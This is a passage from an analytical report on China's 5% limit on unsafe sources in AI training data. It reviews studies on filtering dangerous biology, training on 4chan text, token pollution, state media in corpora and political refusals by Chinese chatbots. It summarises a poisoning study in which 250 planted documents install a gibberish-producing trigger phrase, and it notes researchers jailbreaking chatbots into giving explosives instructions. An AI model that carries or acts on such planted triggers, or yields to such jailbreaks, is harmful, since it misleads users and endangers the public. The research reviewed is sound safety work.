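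Lin doesn't discuss the 5% limit, but Lin's argument applies to it fairly directly. Regulators could drop the source test and keep the tests of a model's answers. Developers would get more data, but users might not notice much difference because the political restrictions on answers would remain.

Developers may also already be ignoring the most burdensome parts. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. It bases this judgement on incentives and gives no example of a violation. Lin describes similar incentives from inside China, saying that companies will produce and trade good data even if its legal status is uncertain, as long as the technology and profits look clear enough.

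A company has little need to cheat on the 5% limit, because it can choose the sample size, the classifier and often what counts as a source.

A binding law could change this. In July 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that either standard is being revised or that a mandatory one will replace them.

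## What experiments and model audits show about cleaning the data

The 5% limit rests on the idea of "safe in, safe out", that a model won't produce what it has never read. Nobody seems to have tested the limit directly by training one model only on sources that pass and an otherwise identical one on sources that fail too. But researchers have trained models on data they cleaned, or deliberately dirtied, for other purposes. Cleaning worked well for keeping specific knowledge out of a model, but much less well for preventing specific behavior.

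### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for cleaning. The researchers tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they searched every document for terms such as "pathogen" and, in the strictest version, deleted any document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8.4% of the main pre-training documents. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword search had flagged.

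The filtered models did no better than random guessing on one of the two main tests of dangerous biology knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected only after pre-training could withstand. This resistance matters for Chinese developers because many of them let anyone download and retrain their models.

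Models trained on the filtered data could still use the removed information when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web routinely retrieves such passages.

The Chinese rule doesn't clearly require developers to remove documents by topic regardless of source, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A respectable virology paper is neither illegal nor unhealthy, so a journal full of such papers would pass the source test. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues used simple tricks in English to get instructions for explosives from DeepSeek's chatbot and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Whatever screening the two companies did had not removed that knowledge.

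### Keeping some toxic text

Removing all abusive language from training data may be a mistake. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, to which they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, at levels from 0% to 25%. Up to 20%, adding more 4chan posts generally made the models more toxic before any treatment, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

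| Treatment after pre-training | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. Weak steering reduced the two models' general language ability by about the same amount. Stronger steering lowered toxicity further, to 2.6 for the 4chan model, but did more damage to its language ability.

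Li and colleagues think a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing as much else. Steering helped most when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and helped less above that. With 5% 4chan, training on pairs of answers brought toxicity down to 33.9, compared with 38.9 with clean data. That 5% is a share of the whole corpus, though, and 4chan itself would fail the source test. The models were also very small by current standards, and anyone who used one trained on 4chan without further treatment would get more toxic output.

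O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

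If they are right, excluding sources under the rule should protect privacy and political secrecy better than it prevents abuse. A home address, a leaked trade secret and an account of a banned protest are all precise knowledge, whereas contempt for an ethnic group is more of a tendency. But nobody appears to have tried the experiment with political facts, and a famous event is probably harder to remove than obscure virology because so many documents mention it.

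### Shares and absolute numbers

A percentage is a poor measure of the danger from data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

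A source of 10,000 pages can pass the 5% test with 500 bad pages, twice the number needed. The corpus check wouldn't help much either. If the clean documents were about as long as the planted ones, a random sample of 4,000 from the largest corpus would have about a 0.6% chance of including any planted document. Even then, the reviewer might pass it, since gibberish isn't among the 29 risks.

These results concern deliberate attacks with a hidden trigger. They don't mean that 250 pornographic pages would make a model produce pornography, and in the 4chan experiments the untreated model's toxicity depended on the share of 4chan data. A percentage limit therefore makes some sense for harmful content that ordinarily appears on the web. Developers need other defences against attackers, such as the anomaly detection that the CAC credits to DeepSeek.

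### How dirty Chinese web text is

Ordinary junk text is a real problem in Chinese training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, found a way to estimate how much there is without seeing a company's data. Before training a model, developers build its vocabulary of tokens by repeatedly merging characters that often appear together. A long phrase gets its own token only if it was common in the text they used, so the vocabulary is evidence of what that text contained.

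The researchers found that 46.6% of the tokens longer than two Chinese characters in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o were polluted, mostly by online gambling (27.7%) and pornography (13.2%). The share was 1% for Qwen, 0.25% for GLM and 0.17% for DeepSeek. Users can notice the effect, since GPT-4o successfully explained 88% of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones.

Chinese regulation may not explain the cleaner vocabularies, since OpenAI's older GPT-4 had no polluted tokens and no such rule applied to it. Companies also reuse vocabularies for years. Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share one, so there is no way to tell from it whether Alibaba's screening changed between them. The cleaner vocabularies probably do mean that Chinese developers took more care over gambling and pornography than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, for whatever reason.

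Zhang and colleagues tested their method on mC4, a public collection of web text. They used it to estimate that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a manual check of the tokens gave 2.14%. Treated as one source, the Chinese part of mC4 would therefore pass the 5% test if only spam and pornography counted, at least when measured by volume of text. Including political and other risks would raise the share.

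Counting by page could change that. One news site's page in mC4 had mostly normal content, with gambling spam at the top and bottom, where the name of one betting game appeared 67 times. A provider that counts whole pages would have to decide whether the spam makes the entire page bad.

### What remains after censorship

The source test counts text that the authorities reject, so text they wrote themselves passes easily. Waight and colleagues (2026) studied how such text affects models in *State media control influences large language models*. According to Princeton SPIA (2026), they compared answers in the languages of 37 countries and found them more favourable to a country's government where its media were less free. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers also looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training dataset.

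The project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares five-word sequences from a training dataset with articles that followed government scripts and articles from the Communist Party's study app. It reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched, about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Fortune (2026) puts the number of matching documents at over three million and notes that the findings don't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models.

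Excluding sources could further increase state media's share of the data on a topic. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents includes 1,000 about a disputed protest, with 200 from state media, 500 from neutral sources and 300 from critical sites. If a provider rejects the critical sites, the state media share of those documents rises from 20% to about 29%. The loss would be hard to notice in the corpus as a whole, because 300 documents are only 0.0003% of it.

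*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) isolated the effect of the source better than tests of finished chatbots can. It compared word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia, had very different associations from those trained on Chinese Wikipedia, according to GovAI's *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship’s Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. Embeddings have no safety training or output filter, so the difference must come from the text. However, they are far simpler than a chatbot, and a large model is trained on many sources that might offset one another.

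Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, counted over 27 million entries in the encyclopedia Baidu Baike and 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia. He also found that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English.

### Why chatbot audits can't isolate the rule

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

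These refusals are weak evidence about the effect of the 5% limit. Three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, before TC260 issued the limit. In 2025 the CAC reported that Baichuan had "stopped using questionable data sources", but the model with the highest refusal rate dated from two years earlier. A model also usually refuses only if it, or a filter around it, recognises the subject as forbidden. A model that had never read about a person would be more likely to make something up.

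One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the American models the researchers scored. Such answers could come from missing data, but Pan and Xu note that content filtering can also produce inaccurate answers.

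They made two further comparisons to find the cause. Chinese models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models, so the censored Chinese-language internet can't fully explain that gap. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models were much closer to the American ones, so a general lack of ability can't explain it either. But neither comparison shows whether the source test or later controls caused the refusals. A developer that follows the rule also rejects English-language sources, mainly for sensitive content, so source exclusion and political fine-tuning would leave much the same pattern.

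Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found official "information guidance" in all of them. Their study was qualitative and they asked each question a few times, but some of the examples show several controls operating. The downloadable version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking stayed close to the government's position on Xinjiang and Taiwan. The version on Kimi's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions. It began answering others from foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

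A filter outside the model probably caused the refusal halfway through, and web search probably led to the balanced answers. The downloadable version has no such filter, so its answers are better evidence of what the model learned in training. But Moonshot had already fine-tuned that version, so its answers could follow the official line because of the pre-training data, the fine-tuning or both.

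Qwen3 defended the government's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi. That criticism had evidently remained in the training data despite any screening of sources. Qwen2.5 could also discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. For these models at least, much of the political control seems to be added after pre-training.

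To measure the effect of the source test, someone would have to train matching models with and without the rejected sources and compare them before fine-tuning. The biology and 4chan experiments show that a large developer could do this at small scale.

### Protection and hidden censorship

The case for screening training data to protect people is straightforward. Few people want a chatbot trained on Chinese text from betting sites, or one that can reproduce a stranger's address, and children use these services too. Fine-tuning can suppress such material, but people who download a model can often undo that, whereas it is much harder for them to add knowledge the model never learned.

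That durability also makes political exclusion more serious. When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is being withheld. If it has never read about an event, its answer may look complete, and people who know little about the subject are the least likely to notice the omission. Products built on the model will have the same gap. If the findings on biology in *Deep Ignorance* also apply to political facts, a little fine-tuning won't fill that gap, though giving the model the right documents through search might.

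Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make data more uniform and so influence AI built in democracies too. This partly weakens the case against the 5% rule, because developers can't collect posts that censors have already deleted, with or without the source test. The rule probably matters most for foreign and overseas Chinese sites, where people still discuss the censored subjects.

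ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (2024) was more optimistic, judging that Chinese developers had restricted their models' output without ruining their answers to open-ended questions. That answers the worry that censorship makes models less capable overall, but it doesn't help users who want to know what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

Past censorship can also limit how thoroughly a censor can clean data. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Eddie Yang reports that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship before, because it has fewer examples to learn from. Accuracy drops more in a crisis, but uncensored foreign data improve it. A Chinese company that wants a good classifier for the source test may therefore need to keep text that it must not use to train its chatbot.

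Developers outside China also screen data, and some use domain blocklists that exclude whole websites, much as the source test does. They usually choose the categories themselves, and no government tells them to count criticism of the state toward a 5% limit. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Chinese providers at least have to report on their source tests to a regulator, although the public can't see the reports.
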